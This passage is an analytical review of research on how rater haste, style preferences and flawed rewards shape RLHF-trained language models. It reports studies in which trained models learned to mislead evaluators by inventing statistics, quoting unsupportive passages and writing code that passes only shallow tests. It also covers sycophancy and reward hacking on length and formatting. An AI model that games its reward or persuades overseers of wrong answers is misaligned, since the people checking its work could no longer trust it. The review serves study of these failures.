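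In the remaining 4,039 ratings, people chose the word-heavy version 52.4% of the time. A chi-square test gave a probability below 1% that an even split would produce a share this far from half. But that test treats the ratings as independent, although each person and each pair contributed many. Juzek and Ward also fitted a mixed-effects model, which allows for this, and reported a z-score of 33.2. That score tests whether the share differs from zero, not from one half. An estimate of 0.524 with that z-score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the share is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. The result is suggestive, but chance could easily have produced it.

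The preference also reversed for one word. When the word-heavy version contained "nuanced", people chose it 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Judging by those shares, about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word. Juzek and Ward hadn't planned this comparison. They suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out and put people off, which would mean that a feature readers notice at a glance can count against an answer as well as for it.

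The reversal is hard to reconcile with the idea that raters' taste explains the overuse, because "nuanced" had the largest increase of any word. If Llama's raters had shared this dislike, preference training should have made the word rarer, but it became more than 80 times as common. Llama's raters may have had different tastes from the people in the experiment, who made their choices after such words had become known as signs of AI writing.

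Juzek and Ward suggest that raters may prefer certain words because they skim unfamiliar text and take those words as a sign of quality. They didn't test this, and they list raters' age, location and dialect as other possible explanations.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

A confident tone can make a wrong answer harder to spot. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) began by measuring how much different errors affect people's overall opinion of an answer. One group of online workers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them written by language models, and another group scored the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the user's own information lowered it much less.

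The second group may have cared little about accuracy or may have failed to notice the errors. To study noticing, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer in different styles. One instruction asked for a cautious and uncertain tone, for instance, and another for an authoritative and persuasive one. Workers marked errors in 1,500 of these answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of about 300 themselves. Leaving out answers in which the model refused, the two groups found these error rates:

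| Style of answer | Factual errors found by workers | Factual errors found by researchers | Misstated information found by workers | Misstated information found by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As the tone became more assertive, the researchers found more factual errors and the workers found fewer. The workers' error rate fell from more than half of the researchers' rate in cautious answers to less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. The researchers marked only about 60 answers in each style, so a rate of 24.6% corresponds to about 14 answers. They also knew what they were testing, and they concede that their marks weren't strictly unbiased.

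Complex language didn't have the same effect. Workers marked factual errors in 5.1% of answers in simple language and 4.4% of those in technical language, but the difference wasn't significant. The researchers also found fewer errors in the technical answers, so in this case the workers' slightly better opinion of them was justified.

A bad first impression can also distort how raters mark errors. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer to a different prompt. Workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though the mismatch didn't affect whether its statements were true.

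Workers earned £0.60 for marking errors in a pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair must have taken less than 2.8 minutes. In that time a worker had to read the prompt and both answers, look for at least seven kinds of error in each, and do any fact-checking with Wikipedia or Google, as the instructions asked. The missed errors may therefore reflect haste as much as trust in a confident voice. The pressure came from payment per task, since the workers had no reported deadline. Hosking and colleagues kept the pay the same across styles, so they measured the effect of tone at one fairly quick pace and not how that effect changes with the time available.

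Workers' ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. The researchers note that the cause could run either way, since good answers may sound more assertive. They also looked for signs that training amplifies the preference for assertiveness. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models, and Cohere's Command 52B sounded the least.

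Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence because the two models differ in many ways besides RLHF, including size and training data. Cohere had also tuned Command on human preference scores, but unlike in RLHF, the model did not write new answers during training. A proper test would start both kinds of training from the same base model. Still, the comparison shows that a model can earn a high quality score with less assertive answers than Llama's.

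They cite a related study by Kabir and colleagues of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. People preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Both teams attribute their results to style, which in ChatGPT's case was wordy and chatty.

Agreement with the user is also easy to see. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that optimizing a model for human preferences can sacrifice truthfulness for sycophancy. A rater can tell whether an answer agrees with the user from the prompt and the answer's first line, but may need to do a search to find out whether the user was right. Time pressure could therefore strengthen a preference for agreement, just as it favors the polished wrong answer in the earlier example. The finding doesn't depend on time pressure, though, since raters who share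 a user's mistake would prefer agreement however much time they had.

### Lawyers' quick comparisons

In the study by Yang and colleagues, lawyers spent less than half as long comparing two documents as scoring one against a rubric, a detailed list of criteria, but the comparisons were more accurate by the study's own standard. Claude Opus 4.6 had written versions of 30 pieces of legal work at three levels, following instructions to make the analysis, precision, completeness and other qualities excellent, good or intermediate. Lawyers comparing two versions chose the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores favored the higher-level version 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. On about three-quarters of the rubric's criteria, versions from different levels received the same number of points.

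Length complicates this result, because the higher-level version was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. A person who always picked the longer document would have chosen the higher-level one almost every time. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up in which they kept the excellent document and had the model lengthen the weaker one. For example, a weaker document that had been 400 words shorter than the excellent one became about 400 words longer than it.

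Twelve of the lawyers returned and judged 300 of these altered pairs. They chose the excellent document in 43.7% of them, compared with 70.3% of the original pairs, a drop of 26.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11 to 41). If reversing the length changed nothing else, length accounts for about two-thirds of the excellent documents' original advantage. On the same assumption, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent document 57% of the time if both documents had been the same length.

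The experiment shows that practicing lawyers, judging text from a 2026 model in their own field, can prefer a document written to a lower standard when it is longer. This preference isn't necessarily a bias, since a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and rewriting the weaker document at greater length may have improved it.

Yang and colleagues also split the results at the median time. Lawyers chose the higher-level version in 64.9% of the faster comparisons and 70.8% of the slower ones. The slower judgments seem slightly better, but they also favored length more often, because the higher-level version was nearly always the longer one. One would expect the opposite if haste were the main reason for preferring long documents. However, the lawyers chose their own pace, so the tasks or the people may have differed between the two halves.

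The comparison by experience has the same problem. Lawyers with 20 or more years in practice chose the higher-level version 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may have judged less carefully, or they may have been less impressed by length.

### How people read two answers

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded which parts of the answers raters read. They blurred the text so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. Three hundred people each judged ten pairs of answers from a public preference dataset, choosing the more helpful answer in each pair. Every pair got three judgments.

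The instructions asked raters to read both answers carefully, but they tended to skip the later parts. An error near the end would therefore be less likely to affect their choice than one near the beginning. A prompt and two answers together averaged only about 356 words. The mouse method may have encouraged some of the skipping, because revealing words takes more effort than looking at them. The pay may have too, since each person got $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, and the pairs alone would take a typical reader almost 15 minutes.

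People went back to text they had already read in 54% of the judgments. They went back to the answer they eventually chose in 38.4% of judgments and to the rejected answer in 25.4%. When they reread anything, they usually finished with the answer they chose, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as a last check before submitting. A rater with more time might therefore spend much of it on an answer they already favor. The data don't show whether rereading that answer makes the rater more likely to find its errors or more attached to it.

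*Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023) timed separate parts of a rating. Raters took longer to judge qualities such as accuracy than to judge presentation, even though the questions on presentation came first. Low ratings also took longer than high ones. This was partly because raters had to identify specific problems when they gave a low rating, but the pattern also held among the higher ratings, which had no such requirement. If criticism takes longer than praise, raters paid a fixed fee per task have a reason to be lenient.

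### Whether people stand by their choices

Some labels may record a choice that the same person wouldn't make again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer drew on stored information about them and the other didn't. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 cases (68%).

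People chose the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". With only ten people, all of these figures are rough. If the 75 choices are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall figure runs from about 57% to 79%, but the true uncertainty is larger because the same ten people made all the choices.

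Random error alone could explain agreement at this level. Suppose each person has a fixed preference but records the opposite with probability $e$ on each occasion. Ignoring ties, the two choices then match with probability

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2$$

which equals 0.68 when $e$ is 0.2. One label in five would be wrong by the rater's own standard, but the errors would average out over many labels. The figure could also reflect real changes of mind over three days. Neither explanation requires haste, and the study didn't vary how long people had.

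People may also fail to notice when a recorded choice isn't theirs, which psychologists call choice blindness. Wu (2026) asked people to compare unfamiliar texts and secretly swapped some of their choices. Participants missed 91% of the swaps. This suggests that many of the preferences were weak, though participants might also have missed swaps because they weren't paying attention or had forgotten a choice that was clear at the time.

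In a separate experiment on reward models, Wu found that it took corrupting between one-sixth and one-third of the labels to halve the reward signal. This is similar to the result from the earlier formula for label noise, in which randomly reversing a quarter of raters' choices halves the preferred answer's lead over an even split. A reward model can therefore learn from labels that people barely remember making, provided the errors don't favor one kind of answer.

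Ghafouri and colleagues found signs that raters sometimes give scores without having a firm opinion. In PRISM, one of two datasets they studied, people scored model answers from 0 to 100. The researchers found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges scored by the same person, and in 136 of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. People probably have no firm opinion about a model's reply to "Hello", but the task required them to score it.

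In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to an AI would be. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of the requests.

Noise around a shared opinion wouldn't usually change so many verdicts. The less consistent half of raters were also more permissive, giving harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average. Part of this link may be arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Consistent raters can still be wrong, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the inconsistent ones would produce a better reward model.

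The 18.6% also describes ratings of requests, not choices between answers, so it can't be applied directly to preference labels. The researchers had no data on time pressure. They argue that inattention doesn't fully explain the inconsistency, because raters who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. Demographic and psychological traits explained little of the difference between raters, so a developer couldn't easily screen out inconsistent people before hiring.

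### Speed and agreement between raters

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) found no link between how fast raters worked and how much they agreed with one another. If haste mostly made people careless, faster raters should agree less. Three native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language, labeled 3,565 tweets by sentiment, such as positive, negative or neutral, while software recorded the time of every label. The time between labels was nearly the same whether or not all three agreed on a tweet.

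The raters sped up over the project, from a median of about 20 seconds per tweet to less than nine. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the last. But their speed increased most early on, while agreement held steady, and agreement fell most after their speed had leveled off.

The best predictor of agreement was whether the raters had worked at about the same time. Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three labeled within a minute of one another and 0.65 for tweets they labeled more than a day apart. Two of the raters also gave longer runs of identical labels in later batches, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were labeling without much thought. Raters' attention can apparently fade without a matching change in their speed.

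A tweet takes seconds to read and usually contains nothing to look up, so these results are weak evidence about raters who need ten minutes to check an answer. Evidence from longer texts is mixed. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, leaving out the fastest of the seven raters changed the results about as much as leaving out some of the much slower ones. De Langis and colleagues found that longer reading times went with lower agreement. Their likely explanation is uncertainty, since people read for longer and disagree more when the choice is hard. Rereading went with higher agreement, so how people used their time seems to have mattered as well as how much they took.

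Agreement between raters is also a poor measure of how haste affects accuracy. In the earlier invented example of a polished wrong answer and a plain correct one, two raters working independently would agree 56% of the time after one minute of checking, 51% after three minutes and 67% after 15. The one-minute raters agree more often than the three-minute raters because fewer of them have found the error, so a developer who compared those two limits by agreement alone would choose the shorter one.

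## Experiments that train models on imperfect approval

Hosking and colleagues compared finished models that differed in many ways, so they couldn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Other researchers have started from a single model, trained it on a flawed reward and measured what changed. Depending on the study, the reward failed to penalize errors, favored bold text or favored long answers. None of them trained one model on labels from hurried raters and another on labels from unhurried raters.

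*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to studying time limits. The researchers trained models with RLHF, then gave people three or ten minutes to decide whether the models' outputs were correct.

### Correctness, approval and the training reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward, $R^*$, is what the developer wants, which in this experiment is a correct output. The human reward, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the verdict of one person with limited time. The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is an automatic substitute for that verdict and the only reward the algorithm maximizes. The researchers expected a policy to exploit errors in the training reward and, because that reward imitates human judgment, to mislead people in the same way.

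The question-answering experiment used QuALITY, a set of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. Several people without a time limit had established the right answer to each question. The researchers kept that answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming experiment used APPS, a set of algorithm problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. The starting models were Llama 2 7B for questions and Deepseek-Coder 7B for programs, both after supervised fine-tuning.

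The researchers then ran PPO with three training rewards:

- For questions, a task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 human judgments of answers and their supporting arguments. The people who made these judgments had no time limit.
- Also for questions, a general reward model learned from 38,716 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
- For programming, a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 if it didn't.

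The three- and ten-minute limits applied only to the people who evaluated the models, so the experiment shows what hurried evaluators miss but not how training on hurried labels affects a model. Arena users may hurry by choice. Wen and colleagues say such feedback often comes from anonymous people who spend about a minute on it, but they don't report how long people took over the votes used in the study.

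The programming reward most resembles a hurried rater's label, because the researchers modeled it on how people check code when time is short. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. True correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

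### More approval and more missed errors

The researchers hired 35 experienced readers through the freelance marketplace Upwork, along with 10 engineering and computer science students. They had dropped other candidates for low accuracy, carelessness or cheating. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage on the screen. The students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

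| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the result, reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. The researchers evaluated 250 questions, so a change that small could easily be due to chance.

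The last column covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. Judging by how the researchers drew their sample, each row in that column covers about 100 items. Even with so few, chance is unlikely to explain increases of 18 to 24 points. Depending on the reward, 71% to 90% of the evaluators made more errors on the trained model's outputs.

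With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. Their error rate also rose by much more than their approval rate. If correctness stayed level, the arguments produced after training led evaluators to approve more wrong answers and also to reject about five more correct ones in every 100 outputs.

An average passage has about 3,750 words and takes a typical reader almost 16 minutes, so an evaluator could read less than a fifth of it in three minutes. This may explain why evaluators misjudged more than 40% of answers even before RLHF. They used the full three minutes on answers from both models, and the students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds instead of 540), so a drop in effort doesn't explain the extra errors. But no group had a longer time limit, so the experiment can't show how many of those errors came from time pressure.

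As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness and had people evaluate 160 of the 250 items. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved rose much less than with the flawed rewards. On the questions, evaluators often chose "unsure", because this training rewarded the right answer but not a convincing explanation. The flaws in the training reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, therefore seem to have caused most of the original effect.

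### What the trained models wrote

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, but after RLHF it was more persuasive. In one answer about open-access publishing, the trained model supported the wrong choice with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. In other cases, the model quoted real fragments of the passage that didn't support its answer. Such quotations can mislead even an evaluator who looks them up.

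The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. Before RLHF, an argument might begin by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other, which made the mistake easy to spot. After RLHF, the arguments supported one answer throughout, and their reasoning errors were subtler.

The programming model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. In one example, the model's program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but failed the evaluator's first test. Its program from after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests but passed all of the evaluator's, so the evaluator had no sign that it was worse.

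Incorrect programs also became harder to read after RLHF. They had fewer helper functions, which divide code into named parts, and more possible paths through the code. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own tests. The trained model made fewer of the mistakes evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues tried to detect the incorrect programs from the model's internal activations. Their method did little better than guessing on the RLHF model, although a similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

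### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that it cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before the question-answering policy saw it. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to determine the answer.

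The reward models' inputs didn't include the passage. The critique faults the original paper for not mentioning this, although a table in the paper's appendix lists the task-specific reward model's inputs, and the passage isn't among them. With these inputs, the policy could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have identified it, so the policy could increase its reward mainly by arguing more convincingly.

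When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original training, the policy ended up choosing a single letter, A or B, in about 98% of its answers. Before any RLHF, the fine-tuned model that Wen's team released already chose B 88.5% of the time.

They then reran the experiment with the general reward model and gave both it and the policy the full passage. The passage was too long for Llama 2, so they switched to Llama 3.1 8B. They also had the policy reason before answering instead of afterward, and rewrote the prompts, which now told both models that a checking system would mark whether each quotation matched the passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

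This result shows that RLHF can improve accuracy on this task when the models have access to the evidence. But Chandna and colleagues ran only one of the three setups and had no human evaluators. They also changed several things at once, so the quotation check alone could have discouraged invented evidence.

They separated some of these changes with an ablation, rerunning the experiment with the new model and prompts but again withholding the full passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing passages largely explain why the policy didn't learn to answer correctly. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, and such a fall was their criterion for reward hacking, or over-optimization. The newer model or the new prompts must therefore have been enough to remove the fall, but the researchers didn't test which.

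The criterion is also weak, because the original fall of about two points is hard to distinguish from no change. A policy that keeps the same accuracy while its arguments become more convincing would pass this test and still mislead people, and only human evaluators could have revealed that.

### The reply, and what remains of the result

Wen's team replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They argued that people with limited time can't check a long passage for every answer, so a reward model that isn't given the passage stands in for such a rater. They also said that shortening inputs is common in RLHF software, and that they had never prompted the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

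Judging without the passage is harder than judging under a short deadline. In three minutes, a rater can read part of the passage or look for one quotation, and so catch some fabrications, but the reward model had no passage to check against and could catch none. It resembles a rater with no time to check, who in the earlier two-answer example would choose the wrong answer 73% of the time. Chandna and colleagues add that the human judges in the work that inspired the design also lacked the full story but had other sources of information.

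The reply is less convincing about the policy, which can still read the passage when the rater is in a hurry. With the full text, it can earn approval by finding the right answer, and the covariance result implies that correct answers will become more common if the reward favors them. Taking away the text removes most of that opportunity, which probably makes persuasion look more attractive than it is in ordinary training.

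The critique doesn't undermine the measurements of human judgment, since people with three minutes approved 65 to 70% of the trained models' wrong answers, whatever led the models to write them. But the question-answering results are now weak evidence that standard RLHF produces such models, and the size of the effect in ordinary training is unknown. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute that this experiment measured it.

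The programming results are stronger. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this part, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

The programming task also compared shallow and thorough checking by training one model on the two simplest tests and the control on all of them. The thorough reward improved correctness and had less effect on how many wrong programs people approved. Both rewards came from software, so the comparison doesn't measure the mistakes people make in a hurry, but it does support the claim that training on shallow checks leads to outputs that pass only shallow checks.

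*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found higher approval alongside less reliable text. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating for satisfaction. On the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with statements that are literally true).

### Bold text and lists

Formatting is easier to study than persuasion because a program can count it. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared preferred and rejected answers in several large datasets. In the table below, the human choices are about 50,000 votes by Chatbot Arena users. The GPT-4 choices come from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares other models' answers with its own.

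| Feature | Preferred by people | Rejected by people | Preferred by GPT-4 | Rejected by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
| Answers with bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Answers with a list | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Answers with an exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |

People and GPT-4 both chose longer and more heavily formatted answers, and the differences were mostly larger for GPT-4. These figures don't show that formatting caused the choices, because stronger models may both use more lists and give better answers. A list can also make instructions easier to follow.

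To isolate the effect of formatting, the researchers removed a given feature from answers that had it, producing 200 otherwise identical pairs per feature. Counting ties as half, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs and the version with a list in about 76%. Several public reward models preferred bold text in more than 95% of pairs. The researchers didn't show these pairs to people, so the experiment doesn't measure how much formatting alone affects human raters.

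They then tested how many biased labels it takes to change a reward model. They removed every example containing the feature from UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4, and added a small number of the matched pairs, always labeling the formatted answer as the winner. After training a reward model on this data, they had it score new matched pairs.

| Biased pairs added | Formatted version scores higher: bold text | Formatted version scores higher: lists |
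|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. That was enough to raise the preference for lists by 20 points. The preference percentages measure how often the formatted version scored higher, not by how much, so a small but consistent gap in reward can produce a large percentage.

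So few biased pairs were enough partly because no other examples contradicted them. The two answers in each added pair differed only in formatting, so the reward model could fit the label only by scoring formatting higher. The researchers had also deleted all other examples with that formatting, so the biased pairs were the only evidence about it, even though they made up less than 1% of the dataset. If hurried raters supplied 1% of an ordinary dataset, other raters' labels for formatted answers would dilute their influence.

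The policy then acquired the bias during training. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO, using each of four reward models to choose the winning and losing answers. The model's use of lists and bold text rose in all four cases, even with the reward model that had received no biased pairs. That reward model still slightly preferred bold text, and the policy already used many lists and much bold text, which training could amplify.

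The researchers started from a model with lighter formatting and compared a single round of DPO on about 60,000 prompts with three rounds of 20,000, in which the model wrote new answers each time. After one round, the model trained in three rounds used about as much formatting as the single-round model did after all its training, and it continued to add more. PPO also led to more formatting than a single round of DPO. Their explanation is that a model that keeps writing new answers during training can find and exploit a reward model's preferences more efficiently.

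The settings may explain part of the difference. After each round, the researchers made the latest model the new base policy for the KL penalty. In the ideal case, each round then multiplies every answer's probability by $e^{\beta r}$, so three rounds with the same reward are equivalent to one round with three times the optimization strength. PPO also began with a weaker KL penalty than DPO, with a coefficient of 0.01 compared with 0.1.

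### Length in early open models

Before 2023, researchers had noticed that RLHF made answers longer, but mostly treated the added length as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that length accounted for much of the improvement in reward. They trained models based on the first Llama 7B on three datasets. WebGPT contains human choices between answers to questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains good and bad answers that a language model was instructed to write.

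To separate length from other improvements, they sorted answers into groups spanning 20 tokens and compared rewards within each group:

$$\text{non-length gain} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\big)$$

Here $\bar r_b$ is the average reward of answers in length group $b$, before or after PPO, $n_b$ is the number of answers in the group, and $N$ is the total number of answers. If a model raised its reward only by writing longer answers, the gain within each group would be zero.

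| Dataset | Longer answer preferred in the labels | Correlation of reward with length | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers had similar lengths before and after training. A stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, but the share was still only 15%.

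The human labels favored longer answers only slightly. Always picking the longer WebGPT answer would have matched the human choice 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the reward model learned. Its predictions had low confidence for most pairs, and the confident ones, including those that were wrong, mostly favored the longer answer. Length is easy to learn, so a reward model that fails to learn subtler qualities depends on it heavily. A rater without time to check answers may also favor longer ones, but a reward model can learn to rely on length even from labels that only slightly favor it.

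The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that considered nothing but length:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

This reward is highest when an answer has the target length $L$, which ranged from 120 to 250 tokens. Language models acting as judges preferred the trained models' answers to the starting model's answers 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Answers from models trained using PPO with the learned reward models were preferred 58%, 58% and 63% of the time.

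The judges may have favored length, but that can't fully explain the result. When the researchers drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time on WebGPT, although it was longer on average than the answers from length-only training. Training for length while keeping the model close to the starting model apparently made answers more descriptive as well as longer.

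Of the three datasets Singhal and colleagues used, only WebGPT had labels from people hired to compare answers. Reward models trained on upvotes and automatically generated pairs also favored length, so longer answers after RLHF aren't evidence that raters were rushed. Singhal and colleagues tried several corrections, but none worked on all three datasets.

### Length in newer reward models

Length bias has persisted in some later reward models. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) reports that reward models still often favor longer answers because they fail to separate length from quality. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.37 between length and reward in an open 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. In three Skywork reward models, which their developers had trained to have no length bias, correcting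 for length changed the rewards for shorter answers by less than 10%.

Removing one bias can make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for every token:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens in } y}{100}$$

They tried $\lambda$ at 0, 4 and 8, with four runs at each setting. Without the penalty, training didn't change the model's expressed confidence or its accuracy, so RLHF alone didn't make this model overconfident. With the penalty, answers became shorter as intended, but the model expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.

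Lamparth and colleagues argue that surface features are linked, so when a penalty stops one of them from raising the reward, training shifts toward others that the reward model still scores highly. The penalty may also have reduced expressions of doubt directly, because they add length. At $\lambda=8$, a ten-token caveat lowers the reward by 0.8 points, a loss the model can avoid by leaving the caveat out.

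## Style and variety in released models

Users often complain that chatbots all sound alike, and measurements partly support them. Hurried raters are one of several possible causes. Outsiders mostly see only finished models, but a few developers also publish versions from every stage of training, so researchers can at least find out at which stage a habit appeared.

### One answer to a request for a random choice

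Asking a model for a random pick is a clean test of variety, because no option is better than another. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o a set of options with stated probabilities and asked it to pick one, 200 times. When told to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, the model chose A every time. When the researchers swapped the probabilities, it switched to B. With five equally likely options, it gave the same one in 94.3% of calls. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls, and when the prompt ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52%.

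A higher sampling temperature can't fix this. For some requests, the top option's logit was 14 above the runner-up's. At temperature $T$ the odds between them are $e^{14/T}$, so a 70/30 split needs a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

GPT-4o could still describe the right distribution. Its average error was 0.03 when it wrote out the probabilities in a single answer, compared with 0.52 when it made one pick per call. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between intended and actual probabilities, so always choosing A in the 70/30 case gives 0.30. Verbalized Sampling relies on this ability to describe a distribution.

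OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4o's base version, so Jang and colleagues compared three open models with their base versions. The average error rose from 0.19 in the base version to 0.34 in the tuned one for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. The base models weren't reliable either, and Llama improved with tuning on one of the five tests. Mistral's public description mentions supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF, so a model can apparently lose this kind of variety without any preference labels.

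Raters are unlikely to be the direct cause when a model settles on one answer to a prompt that has no best answer. A person comparing "42" with "17" has no reason to choose either, and ideal KL-penalized training leaves the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers unchanged. A more plausible explanation is that the model learned to settle on one answer by training on prompts that do have a best answer, and that this behavior generalized.

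### Variety at each stage of training

The Allen Institute for AI releases a version of its OLMo models from each stage of training. Jang and colleagues ran their test on every stage of OLMo 2. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied the newer Olmo 3, which comes in a Think version that reasons at length and an Instruct version that answers directly. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

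| Model and measure | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, error in random choices (Jang and colleagues) | 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.411 | 0.442 |
| Olmo 3 Think, share of variety kept (Karouzos and colleagues) | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, share of variety kept (Karouzos and colleagues) | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |

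In OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning and DPO each account for a little over 40% of the total rise in error. In Olmo 3, the split depends on the version. Nearly all of Think's loss of variety came during supervised fine-tuning, when it learned from reasoning that two other models had written, leaving little for DPO to remove. Instruct started fine-tuning from the already narrowed Think model, regained some variety from a broader set of examples, and then lost 23 points during DPO.

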